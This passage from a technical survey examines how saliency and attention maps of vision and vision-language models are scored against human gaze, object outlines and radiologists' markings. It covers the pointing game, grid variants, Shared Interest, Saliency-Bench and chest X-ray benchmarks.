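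| 2 | Relate them to the girl wearing them | Jeans and girl | (2.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.5 |
| 3 | Relate her to a bag on her left | Girl and bag | (3.0 + 1.0)/2 = 2.0 |

In the recordings for this question, people who answered correctly looked at the jeans, the girl and the bag, while those who answered incorrectly were drawn to a conspicuous skirt.

The scale favors concentrated maps. A map spread evenly over a fraction p of the image and zero elsewhere has a standardized value of √((1 − p)/p) inside that area. This is 4.9 if the area covers 4% of the image but only 2.0 if it covers 20%, so a broad map scores lower even when it covers the right object. The evaluation is also weak for questions about objects that are not in the picture. For these, Chen and colleagues used the 20 objects in the scene that most often occur together with the missing one, and a good score is easy to get because only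 the best of the 20 boxes counts.

### Scores for people and models

The models were VQA networks of the late 2010s, and the scores describe their attention weights. Some networks spread these weights over a regular grid of image features, while others gave one weight to each box from an object detector. The table shows one version of each kind, both built on a network called UpDown.

| Operation | People, correct answer | People, incorrect answer | Model with object boxes | Model with grid |
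|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.14 |

People who answered correctly scored higher than people who answered incorrectly on every operation. Part of this gap may be an artifact of pooling. The published totals imply that about two thirds of the answers to the 934 mixed questions were correct, so the maps for incorrect answers combine data from fewer people. This makes them noisier, which lowers their standardized scores. The gap on "query", where the score halves, seems too large for noise alone to explain.

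The model with object boxes had a far higher attention score than the one with a grid, but it had an advantage because its weights could fall only on things that a detector had already marked as objects. On "query" and "or" it also scored higher than people who answered incorrectly. Yet its attention score was highest on "query", where its task performance was lowest, at 0.29 against 0.63 for people. These performance measures differ slightly, since the model's figure is the score it gave the correct answer and the human figure is the share of correct answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model found the object but could not recognize its attributes as well as people can. They also write that people consistently outperformed the models, but "or" is an exception, with 0.81 for the model and 0.73 for people.

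Across individual questions, higher AiR-E correlated with more correct human answers for most operations, but never strongly. The correlation reached 0.33 for "compare" and was only 0.05 for "filter". For the grid model, it was often close to zero or negative.

Changing a model's attention weights directly gives better evidence that they affect its answers. Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's weights with random ones, and accuracy fell by 7.4%. Placing the weights on the correct objects raised accuracy by 8.0%, but the model still made many errors.

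The model sometimes answered correctly while attending to the wrong parts of the image. In one case it could answer a question about a bowl without attending to the bowl, because paper bowls are rare and it had learned which answers are common. In another, the question was about one boy but the model attended to other boys, who shared the attribute that determined the answer.

### The order in which people and models look

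A single map per question discards the order of fixations. To recover some of that order, Chen and colleagues divided each three-second viewing into one-second parts and scored each part against every step of the question.

In the first second, people's gaze stayed close to the center of the image and matched the relevant objects poorly. In the next second, it matched them better, especially the objects needed for the early steps. In the last second, people who answered correctly moved on to the objects needed for the later steps. The gaze of those who answered incorrectly became less accurate.

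The models' attention did not move through the steps in this way. Chen and colleagues examined three networks that compute several attention maps for each question, including a version of the Stacked Attention Network that Das and colleagues had tested. That network's first map already fell on the objects of the fourth step, and its later maps added little. The other two networks' maps also matched the third or fourth step best and mostly missed the early ones.

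Networks differ from people in going straight to the final region, but this is not necessarily a fault. People can look closely at only one place at a time, so they have to find the girl before they can check what is on her left. A network receives all the objects at once and may use the jeans and the girl without giving them much weight. The recordings support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the right order is important for people, but they do not show that a network needs the same order.

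Newer models show little sign of searching in a human order either. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) asked two VLMs to name the places they would examine when searching for an object that was not in the picture. The places were similar to those people looked at, but their order matched the order of human fixations barely better than a shuffled order did. However, the prompt asked for places ranked by likelihood, which may differ from the order of a search. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, often concluded that the object was absent before listing where it might have been.

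The one-second parts also show how slowly a question affects gaze. AiR-D contains at least two questions for 299 images. The rank correlation between maps for different questions about the same image fell from 0.68 in the first second to 0.54 in the next and 0.44 in the last. It was 0.71 for the whole viewing. A model can agree well with human maps without using the question, as the task-free model did on VQA-HAT, so a map from a different question about the same image is a stricter baseline than a central blob.

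### VQA-MHUG: gaze on the question and the image

People also have to read the question, and models compute attention weights for its words as well as for the image. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) recorded gaze on both. Forty-nine people read questions and then viewed the images, with no time limit. The dataset has 3,990 question-image pairs, with three viewers each. Sood and colleagues chose questions that are easy for people but hard for machines, and balanced them across 12 types of reasoning, such as counting or reading text in the image.

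To check whether the gaze maps contained the evidence needed to answer the questions, researchers masked 300 images so that only the regions viewers had looked at remained visible. Two new participants answered 62.4% of the questions correctly from the masked images, compared with 63.9% for the original viewers, who had seen the full images.

The study compared the maps with the attention weights of five networks that won or came second in the yearly VQA competition between 2017 and 2020. One of them, MCAN, appears in two versions, one using a grid of image features and the other object regions. Accuracy is for the full validation set. The last two columns show whether a network was more likely to answer a question correctly when its attention agreed better with people's.

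| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation, image | Rank correlation, text | Text agreement predicts correct answers | Image agreement predicts correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 | Yes | Yes |
| MCAN, regions | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 | Yes | No |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 | Yes | Weakly |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 | Yes | Yes |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 | Yes | No |

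The human ceiling for images was 0.769, and a fixed central map scored 0.473. All five networks beat the central map, but the most accurate, the grid version of MCAN, did so only narrowly and had the lowest agreement with human gaze on the image. Among the other four, which use object regions, higher agreement went with higher accuracy, as Das and colleagues had observed for their two networks. These correlations are much higher than the 0.26 reported in 2016, but the human maps also differ. Gaze maps are more concentrated at the center than mouse-based ones, and the VQA-HAT maps correlate with these gaze maps at only 0.612.

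Networks with higher average agreement on text were not more accurate. The two most accurate networks have correlations close to zero, while Pythia and MFB have the highest. Within each network, however, answers were more likely to be correct on questions with better text agreement. Sood and colleagues found this with a regression that predicted how correct each answer was from text agreement, image agreement and their interaction. Text agreement was a significant predictor for all five networks. Sood and colleagues count image agreement as significant for three, although the result for Pythia (t = −1.83) would miss the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

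These findings are compatible because one comparison is between networks and the other is between questions. The regression alone cannot establish Sood and colleagues' conclusion that making text attention more human would improve accuracy. A short, plainly worded question may be easy to answer and also leave little room for people and networks to weight its words differently, so agreement and accuracy could rise together without either causing the other.

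Later work has continued to find that closer agreement with human gaze does not always come with higher accuracy. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) trained a current VLM to explain its answers with references to image locations taken from people's fixations. Using fixations from unrelated examples instead reduced agreement with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but accuracy hardly changed (55.9% and 55.8%). On 200 visual puzzles from the benchmark *Mind's Eye* (2026), models were more accurate when they gave more attention to the correct option (r = 0.34). But even on the quarter of the puzzles where they gave it the most attention, they remained well below the human accuracy of over 80%.

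### Gaze from people who answered incorrectly

The standard maps in both datasets include the gaze of people who answered incorrectly. In AiR-D, more than a fifth of the answers were wrong. For 20.4% of the image-question pairs in VQA-MHUG, at least two of the three viewers gave answers that none of the original annotators had given, although some of these may differ only in wording. Sood and colleagues still averaged the gaze of all three viewers.

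Leaving out incorrect answers makes little difference to the average score when there are many viewers. In AiR-D, doing so raised AiR-E on "query" from 3.95 to 4.17, the largest change for any operation, and slightly lowered it on "verify". With only three viewers, one who missed the relevant object contributes a third of the map.

Gaze before an incorrect answer is also far from random. Chen and colleagues measured how well one person's gaze distribution predicts another's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.895 among people who answered correctly, 0.864 among those who answered incorrectly and 0.872 between the two groups. The last two scores are close, so the people who answered incorrectly had no shared gaze pattern that set them apart from those who answered correctly.

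Viewers who answer correctly may differ from those who don't in whether they looked at one small object. *Beyond Average* (2024), a study of individual viewers, describes two people from AiR-D who answered incorrectly. One searched the table instead of the nightstand, and the other explored the living room but not the kitchen. Such a difference would barely change a rank correlation over the whole image, although it decided the answer. If the reference map comes mainly from people who missed the nightstand, a model that finds it can score lower for doing so.

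One remedy is to use only the gaze of people who answered correctly, as Zhang did for the search task. This does not remove everyone who missed the evidence, because some of them guess right. If 20% of viewers get a yes-or-no question wrong and all of them were guessing, then about another 20% guessed correctly, and they make up a quarter of the viewers whose gaze is kept.

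## The pointing game and object outlines

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which relies on the object outlines in existing datasets. Researchers still use it to compare saliency methods.

### How the game works

The evaluator picks a class annotated in an image, such as "dog", and computes a saliency map for that class, whether or not the network would have predicted it. The result is a hit if the map's highest point falls on any annotated dog or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each class is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses, and the final score is the average accuracy over all classes.

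Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a person, and the dog's box extends from 100 to 180 pixels across and from 60 to 140 pixels down. The map for "dog" peaks at (190, 120), on the leash. This is 10 pixels outside the box, so the tolerance makes it a hit. The map for "person" peaks on the dog, 50 pixels from the person's box, and misses. The hit counts toward the dog class and the miss toward the person class. If the maps hit 90 of 100 people and 5 of 10 dogs across the dataset, the score is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%, although 86% of all the points were hits.

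The 15-pixel tolerance exists because some saliency maps are very coarse. The class activation maps in the study had only seven cells along the shorter side of the image. If that side is 224 pixels long, each cell covers 32 pixels, and the tolerance is about half a cell. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) still uses the same tolerance for this reason. The tolerance also makes small objects much easier to hit, since a 20-by-20-pixel box grows to 50 by 50 pixels, more than six times its original area.

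### Excitation Backprop and the difficult images

Zhang and colleagues designed the game to test their saliency method, Excitation Backprop. The method assigns a probability of 1 to the output for the chosen class and passes it down through the network. Each neuron divides the probability it receives among its inputs in proportion to each input's activation times its connecting weight, and inputs with negative weights receive nothing. For example, a neuron with inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.4 gives half of its probability to the input of 2 and half to the input of 1. The map consists of the probability that reaches each location in a chosen layer.

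This plain version does not separate objects well. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant map also covered the zebra. The contrastive version therefore reverses the signs of the output weights to compute a second map for "not elephant", then subtracts it from the elephant map. This cancels what the two maps share and leaves the evidence specific to elephants.

The game used 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which has boxes around the objects, and 40,137 from COCO, which has exact outlines. COCO has 80 classes and many crowded scenes. The table shows the hit rates for GoogleNet, one of the three networks tested.

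| Method | VOC, all images | VOC, difficult | COCO, all images | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Class activation map (CAM) | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3% | 60.4% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

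Always pointing at the center of the image gives a hit rate of 69.5% on VOC, because objects tend to be near the center and many are large. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a difficult subset of images, in which objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The size limit makes a fixed guess less successful, and the other class means a map can fail by highlighting the wrong object. The contrastive method's lead over this center guess grows from about 16 points on all VOC images to about 30 on the difficult ones.

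Even on the difficult images, a method can do fairly well while almost ignoring the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared maps for the classes that VGG16 ranked most and least likely in ImageNet photographs. With plain Excitation Backprop and Guided Backpropagation, the two maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer. In the pointing game on difficult VOC images, the same methods had hit rates of 57.8% and 53.0%, compared with 42.4% for always pointing at the center. Finding a prominent object seems to be enough to beat the center by 10 to 15 points. A map for another class in the same image would be a stricter baseline.

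The result also depends on which network layer the method uses. On all VOC images, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 90.3% at the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, but at most layers it did worse than the center baseline. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole image, so its map can separate two objects only if the layer's feature maps already do, and in earlier layers they mostly don't. Contrastive Excitation Backprop reached 90.7% at its best layer, so it no longer had a clear lead over Grad-CAM. On VGG16, Grad-CAM was ahead, with 86.6% against 82.1%.

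### Different scores, different winners

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the maps could be used to draw boxes around objects, and their two methods ranked in the opposite order. They drew the tightest box around the pixels above a threshold and counted it as an error if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was below 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. On about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the plain version had an error rate of 38.7%, the lowest of the seven methods compared, while the contrastive method had an error rate of 57.0%.

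The contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. If that part is an elephant's trunk, the peak counts as a hit, but a box around the trunk is much too small. The plain map covers more of the animal, which improves the box, but its peak is more likely to land on a neighboring zebra. Neither the peak test nor the box test shows which map better describes what the network used.

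Later variants of the game use more of the map than its peak. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts every point above a threshold as a separate hit or miss, because an earlier study had found the original game too easy. The energy-based pointing game, which the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes, measures the share of saliency that falls inside the box. A map with a sharp peak on a dog and 80% of its saliency spread over the grass gets a hit in the original game but 0.2 in the energy-based one.

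The two versions can favor different methods. *READ* (2026) compared saliency methods on 300 video clips with boxes around the objects. For all three network sizes, MambaLRP had the highest pointing score and the best overlap, while the paper's own method had the highest energy score.

Ties for the highest value can also change the result. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of similar pixels and give each patch a single value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may share the maximum. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, LIME and KernelSHAP lost most of their advantage.

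The choice of score matters less when comparing networks using the same saliency method. Bang and colleagues ranked 195 ImageNet classifiers by pointing score and by IoU with the object box, and the two rankings correlated at 0.902. Architecture may explain part of this agreement. Gradient maps of transformers often consist of rectangular patches, and transformers scored lower than convolutional networks overall.

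### When a miss is correct

In one failure that Zhang and colleagues show, the map for "sink" highlights the faucet. They explain that faucets and sinks often appear together, and they describe the network's focus on the faucet as false. But if the network recognizes sinks by their faucets, the map correctly shows how the network works, even though the pointing game counts it as a miss.

They interpret a similar map the same way elsewhere in the paper. Another classifier's map for the label "father" concentrated on the child, and they concluded that the classifier may depend strongly on a child being present to identify a father. The pointing game would count this map as a miss.

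Zhang and colleagues designed the game to measure spatial selectivity, meaning how well a map picks out a named object in a crowded scene. They wanted to use saliency maps to locate objects, so pointing at the faucet counts as an error. The objection applies to people who use the game to judge explanations. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, for example, treats a higher score as a sign of a more accurate explanation method. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) also reports pointing scores, but warns that they measure localization and not faithfulness, because a detector may use regions outside the box.

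A low hit rate also does not show whether the network's use of other regions is harmful. Bang and colleagues trained a smile detector on photographs in which hair color almost always indicated whether the person was smiling. Its accuracy was 93.6% on test photographs with a similar bias but 66.2% on balanced ones, and the peak of its Grad-CAM map never fell on the mouth. Their smile detector whose maps centered on the nose was trained on balanced photographs, but its peak almost never fell on the mouth either. The two hit rates are nearly the same, although only the first network had learned to rely on hair color.

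### Grids and artificial images

The grid pointing game avoids penalizing context by treating the whole photograph as the target. The evaluator combines photographs of different classes into a grid and computes a map for one of the classes. The score is

L = (positive saliency in the correct photograph) / (positive saliency in the whole grid).

In a two-by-two grid of photographs, a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. A map for "sink" that highlights the faucet scores well because the faucet is in the same photograph as the sink. The game also doesn't require object outlines.

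Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the grid pointing game can still penalize a faithful map. The network processes the whole grid of photographs at once, so a dog in one corner can raise the score for a similar breed in another. Their alternative, DiFull, runs each photograph through the network separately and gives each its own output. The other photographs cannot affect that output, so any saliency on them must be wrong. DiFull also puts the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight every instance of the class whether or not the output depends on it.

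Grad-CAM, applied at the last layer, located the correct photograph well in the ordinary grid game. In DiFull it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because averaging the gradient over the whole grid removes the information about which of them mattered. Gradient methods applied to the pixels placed nearly as much positive saliency outside the correct photograph as inside it in the ordinary game, but were almost perfect in DiFull. Their DiFull result is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is always zero. DiFull can expose false saliency but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether a map highlights the right pixels within the correct photograph.

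Rao and colleagues also found that some differences between methods come from the layers they explain. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods go back to the pixels. When both started from the last layer, Integrated Gradients located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. On the network VGG11, applying a wide blur to the pixel map from Integrated Gradients made it better than Grad-CAM.

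Artificial images let evaluators control the evidence. Bang and colleagues, for example, added colored squares to handwritten digits, and *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* similarly places a square marker outside an object's box. Public datasets for such tests include CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, both listed as earlier work in *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). CLEVR-XAI provides questions about images together with masks of the relevant regions. FunnyBirds contains synthetic birds that researchers can alter to see how a network responds. A mask shows what a network *should* use, so evaluators still need to alter the image or plant a cue to find out what it does use.

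### Masks from several people

Unlike a plain outline, drawings pooled from several people can show which parts of an object matter most. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to draw around the area most important for recognizing the object in each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They overlaid the drawings to make a mask that gives more weight to pixels that more people marked. When they compared these masks with LIME maps for the network Inception v3, 39% of the area that LIME highlighted matched the human masks (precision), and LIME covered 58% of the area people had marked (recall).

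Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, added 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, each marked by ten online workers. For animals, the workers tended to select the face. To correct for imprecise drawing, the researchers removed everything outside the object's exact outline, including any context that workers had marked on purpose. Even if all ten workers had circled the faucet to explain a sink, the final mask would leave it out. The masks therefore show which parts of an object matter to people, but not whether its surroundings matter too.

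Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps of 100 cat and dog photographs against both the pooled masks and plain outlines. The score was 1 minus the average absolute difference per pixel. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so largely the same maps did well against both.

Another 200 workers rated how well the maps explained the object in the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with the scores from the pooled masks and 0.268 with those from the outlines. The pooled masks therefore predicted the ratings better, but neither reference predicted them well. Based on the squared correlations, the scores account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively.

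The workers were also more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that included background. Both references penalize background more than the workers did. The experiment tests only plausibility, since Mohseni and colleagues assume that the saliency maps are faithful.

### Shared Interest

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, use separate scores for maps that miss part of the object and maps that include its surroundings. Let G be the set of pixels in the human reference and S the set that the saliency method marks as important. For methods that give every pixel a value, the evaluator has to choose a threshold, such as one standard deviation above the mean. The three scores are

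- IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the overlap between the sets;
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the human region that is salient;
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the salient region that is inside the human region.

If an outline covers 2,000 pixels, the salient region covers 1,000 and they share 800, the saliency coverage is 800/1,000, or 0.8. The ground truth coverage is 800/2,000, or 0.4, and the IoU is 800/2,200, or 0.36. The IoU alone would not show that the salient region is mostly on the object but covers less than half of it.

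Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns. Their examples use LIME maps and boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Scores | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned:* the map covers a trailer truck | *Confuser:* the map covers a moped, but the prediction is "motor scooter" |
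| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | *Sufficient subset:* only a tractor's tire is salient | *Insufficient subset:* the faces of dogs in a shopping cart are salient, and the prediction is "whippet" |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | *Context dependent:* a streetcar and its tracks are salient | *Context confusion:* a truck and a field are salient, and the prediction is "harvester" |
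| Low IoU | *Sufficient context:* a helmet is salient for "snowmobile" | *Distractor:* a church behind a moped is salient, and the prediction is "church" |

Sorting images this way is more useful than a single hit rate because it separates cases that need different responses. The moped and the church point to problems with the labels, while the helmet suggests that the network might fail on a snowmobile without a rider. But the scores don't fully support some of the category names. For example, only a masking test could show that the tire is sufficient.

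In a case study, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes using the patterns to examine a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some maps included skin around the lesion, which the dermatologist found interesting rather than wrong because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible border. Other maps highlighted artifacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. After seeing how many cases depended on the background, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." The outline helped here because an expert interpreted each mismatch. The conclusion also relied on LIME's maps being accurate about the artifacts, which the case study did not test separately.

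In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer applied the three scores to the 100 pooled ImageNet masks, using four networks and two saliency methods. The table shows the average IoU.

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

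Of the models compared, Swin agreed most with people under Grad-CAM and least under XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree more with people than transformers do under XRAI, and that transformers agree more under Grad-CAM. Their results support only the XRAI claim. Under Grad-CAM, Swin has the highest score but the other transformer has the lowest, and the average of the two is below that of the convolutional networks.

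### Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* brings together eight datasets with human markings or object outlines and tests six saliency methods on two convolutional networks. It reports IoU, the pointing score and the results of a masking test that gradually reveals the most salient pixels. The table compares Grad-CAM with RISE on one of the networks, ResNet-18.

| Task | Reference | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, RISE | Pointing, Grad-CAM | Pointing, RISE |
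|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | Human markings | 0.13 | 0.34 | 31% | 33% |
| Natural or urban scene | Human markings | 0.37 | 0.54 | 48% | 36% |
| Lung nodule or none | Radiologists' markings | 0.10 | 0.13 | 24% | 27% |
| Pancreatic tumor or none | Medical outlines | 0.06 | 0.12 | 21% | 25% |
| Prohibited item in baggage X-ray | Inspectors' boxes | 0.12 | 0.15 | 70% | 63% |
| Breed of cat or dog | Object outline | 0.16 | 0.19 | 32% | 37% |
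| Human action | Object outline | 0.40 | 0.44 | 40% | 43% |
| Type of object | Object outline | 0.50 | 0.54 | 22% | 26% |

RISE has a higher IoU than Grad-CAM on all eight tasks, but Grad-CAM has the higher pointing score on scenes and baggage. On baggage, Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU of all six methods and the highest pointing score. The correlation between the two scores varies widely with the saliency method, from 0.09 to 0.85 on ResNet-18.

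RISE also did best in the masking test on five of the eight tasks. This is partly expected, since RISE builds its maps with a similar masking procedure.

For the last three tasks, the benchmark uses foreground outlines in place of human explanations. An outline of a whole dog does not show which features distinguish its breed, so a map that correctly highlights only the ears gets a low IoU. In the scene task, there is no single object to outline.

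The benchmark's written conclusions do not always match its results. One conclusion is that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical tasks, but Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU on both, with either network. Another is that the self-attention of a vision transformer produces better maps than the older methods. But its maps come from a different network than the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

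The pointing scores for object types are surprisingly low. Grad-CAM's hit rate is 22% on those images, which come from PASCAL VOC 2012, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues measured 90.3% on VOC 2007 with a larger network. Pointing at the image center gave about 70% on VOC 2007. Exact outlines are harder to hit than boxes, and the benchmark's formula does not include the 15-pixel tolerance, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. It is also hard to see how maps with an average IoU of 0.50 could have their peak outside the object in 78% of images. The main results include no center baseline, which would have helped show whether the images, the networks or the scoring was responsible.

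## Radiologists' outlines and gaze on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays let researchers compare saliency maps with an expert reference, which can be a radiologist's outline of each abnormality or a recording of the radiologist's gaze. Outlining an abnormality such as a collapsed part of a lung requires a radiologist's expertise, unlike outlining everyday objects in photographs. The comparison is of practical use because medical software may show a heat map beside each prediction to help doctors notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

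### Saliency maps against radiologists' outlines

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes an early benchmark of this kind, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven common saliency methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and edema (fluid in the lungs). Radiologists outlined each finding, and a second group of radiologists marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. All seven methods located the findings less accurately than the second group. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but its gap with the radiologists was widest on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

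*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the same outlines to measure the gap for two networks trained on another hospital's X-rays. The radiologists' chosen point fell inside the outline for 88.8% of 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% with a vision transformer.

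The transformer's score may reflect a poor saliency method more than a poor model. Its Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform and agreed poorly with its LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed fairly well with each other. The score also depends on whether the network detected the finding. DenseNet's hit rate at the same hospital was 54.1% for all outlined findings but 68.7% for those it detected.

Some findings are much easier to hit than others. DenseNet's peak fell on an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the hospital that supplied its training images, but on pleural thickening (in the lining around the lungs) in only 5% of cases at two hospitals in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so even a fixed guess would often hit an enlarged one.

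Radiologists also agree less about the extent of some findings than others. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), five radiologists drew ellipses around the abnormalities they saw. In the second round, the average overlap (IoU) between two radiologists who reported the same finding was 0.75 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.37 for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and 0.27 for abnormalities of the pleura. Ellipses are cruder than outlines, but a saliency map with an IoU of 0.3 could match the agreement between radiologists for one finding and fall far below it for another.

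### Plausible maps and wrong predictions

A doctor can use a heat map to catch errors only if maps for wrong predictions look different from maps for correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a score that doesn't require an outline of the finding. They divided the share of saliency inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers, so a uniform map scores 1.

DenseNet's maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect positive predictions. To measure how well the score separated the two, the researchers calculated how often a correct prediction had a higher score than an incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

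| Hospital | Saliency inside the chest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, USA | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford, USA | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Two hospitals, Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The saliency score was somewhat predictive of errors in Hanoi, but less so than the network's confidence. When Chapagai and colleagues added the score to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the training hospital, the detector performed worse in Hanoi. Once confidence was taken into account, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

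This score is coarse, because a map can lie entirely within the chest and still miss the disease. A radiologist looking at the map might notice more. Still, the result is evidence that a heat map covering the lungs is not enough reason to trust a prediction.

### Medical vision-language models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) also uses the radiologists' outlines from the 2022 benchmark, to test several models that answer questions about X-rays, including three versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. None of the saliency methods placed more than 22% of its saliency inside the outlines for these models.

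That figure is not as low as it sounds, because Grad-CAM maps for a DenseNet classifier, which the study uses as an example of successful localization, placed only 20.9% inside the outline. The peak of the classifier's map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for the attention weights of one fine-tuned MedGemma. These scores alone do not show that the classifier's maps are better.

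In a second test, which gives stronger evidence about the saliency methods, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. For the original MedGemma, the resulting map had a rank correlation of −0.098 with the attention weights on a Spanish dataset, so attention was a poor guide to which patches affected the answer. The map from the hiding test also had 14.8% of its importance inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% for the attention map, so attention understated how much the model used the marked regions.

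Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137 between attention and the effect of hiding patches, but this doesn't mean much because the model hardly used the image. It gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Hiding patches had only a small effect, and little of it came from patches inside the radiologists' boxes.

Researchers can also test whether a model depends on the region a radiologist marked by hiding that region, which doesn't require a saliency map. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a model specialized in chest X-rays, hiding either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On images from Hanoi, hiding the box affected the answer much more than hiding the random region. On the Spanish dataset, the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from zero.

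### Three kinds of network compared with gaze

Stefani and colleagues used gaze instead of outlines to compare a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba. Mamba networks process an image as a sequence of patches, updating an internal state that carries information forward from each patch. The researchers trained the networks only on image labels, so any agreement with gaze arose without direct training for it.

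They computed a saliency map for each predicted class and set any negative values to zero. They then rescaled both this map and the gaze map so that the values in each added up to 1. If P and Q are the two resulting maps and M is their average, (P + Q)/2, the two measures of overlap are

- Jensen-Shannon similarity = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M);
- chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q).

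The sums run over all locations. Identical maps score 1 on both measures. Maps with no location in common score 0 on the first and −1 on the second. The study also reports Pearson correlation.

The table gives the test results. Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps by masking the image instead of using gradients. The methods for the other two networks, both called LRP here, pass the class score backward through the layers.

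| Images | Network and saliency method | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer, LRP | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba, LRP | 84.3% | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
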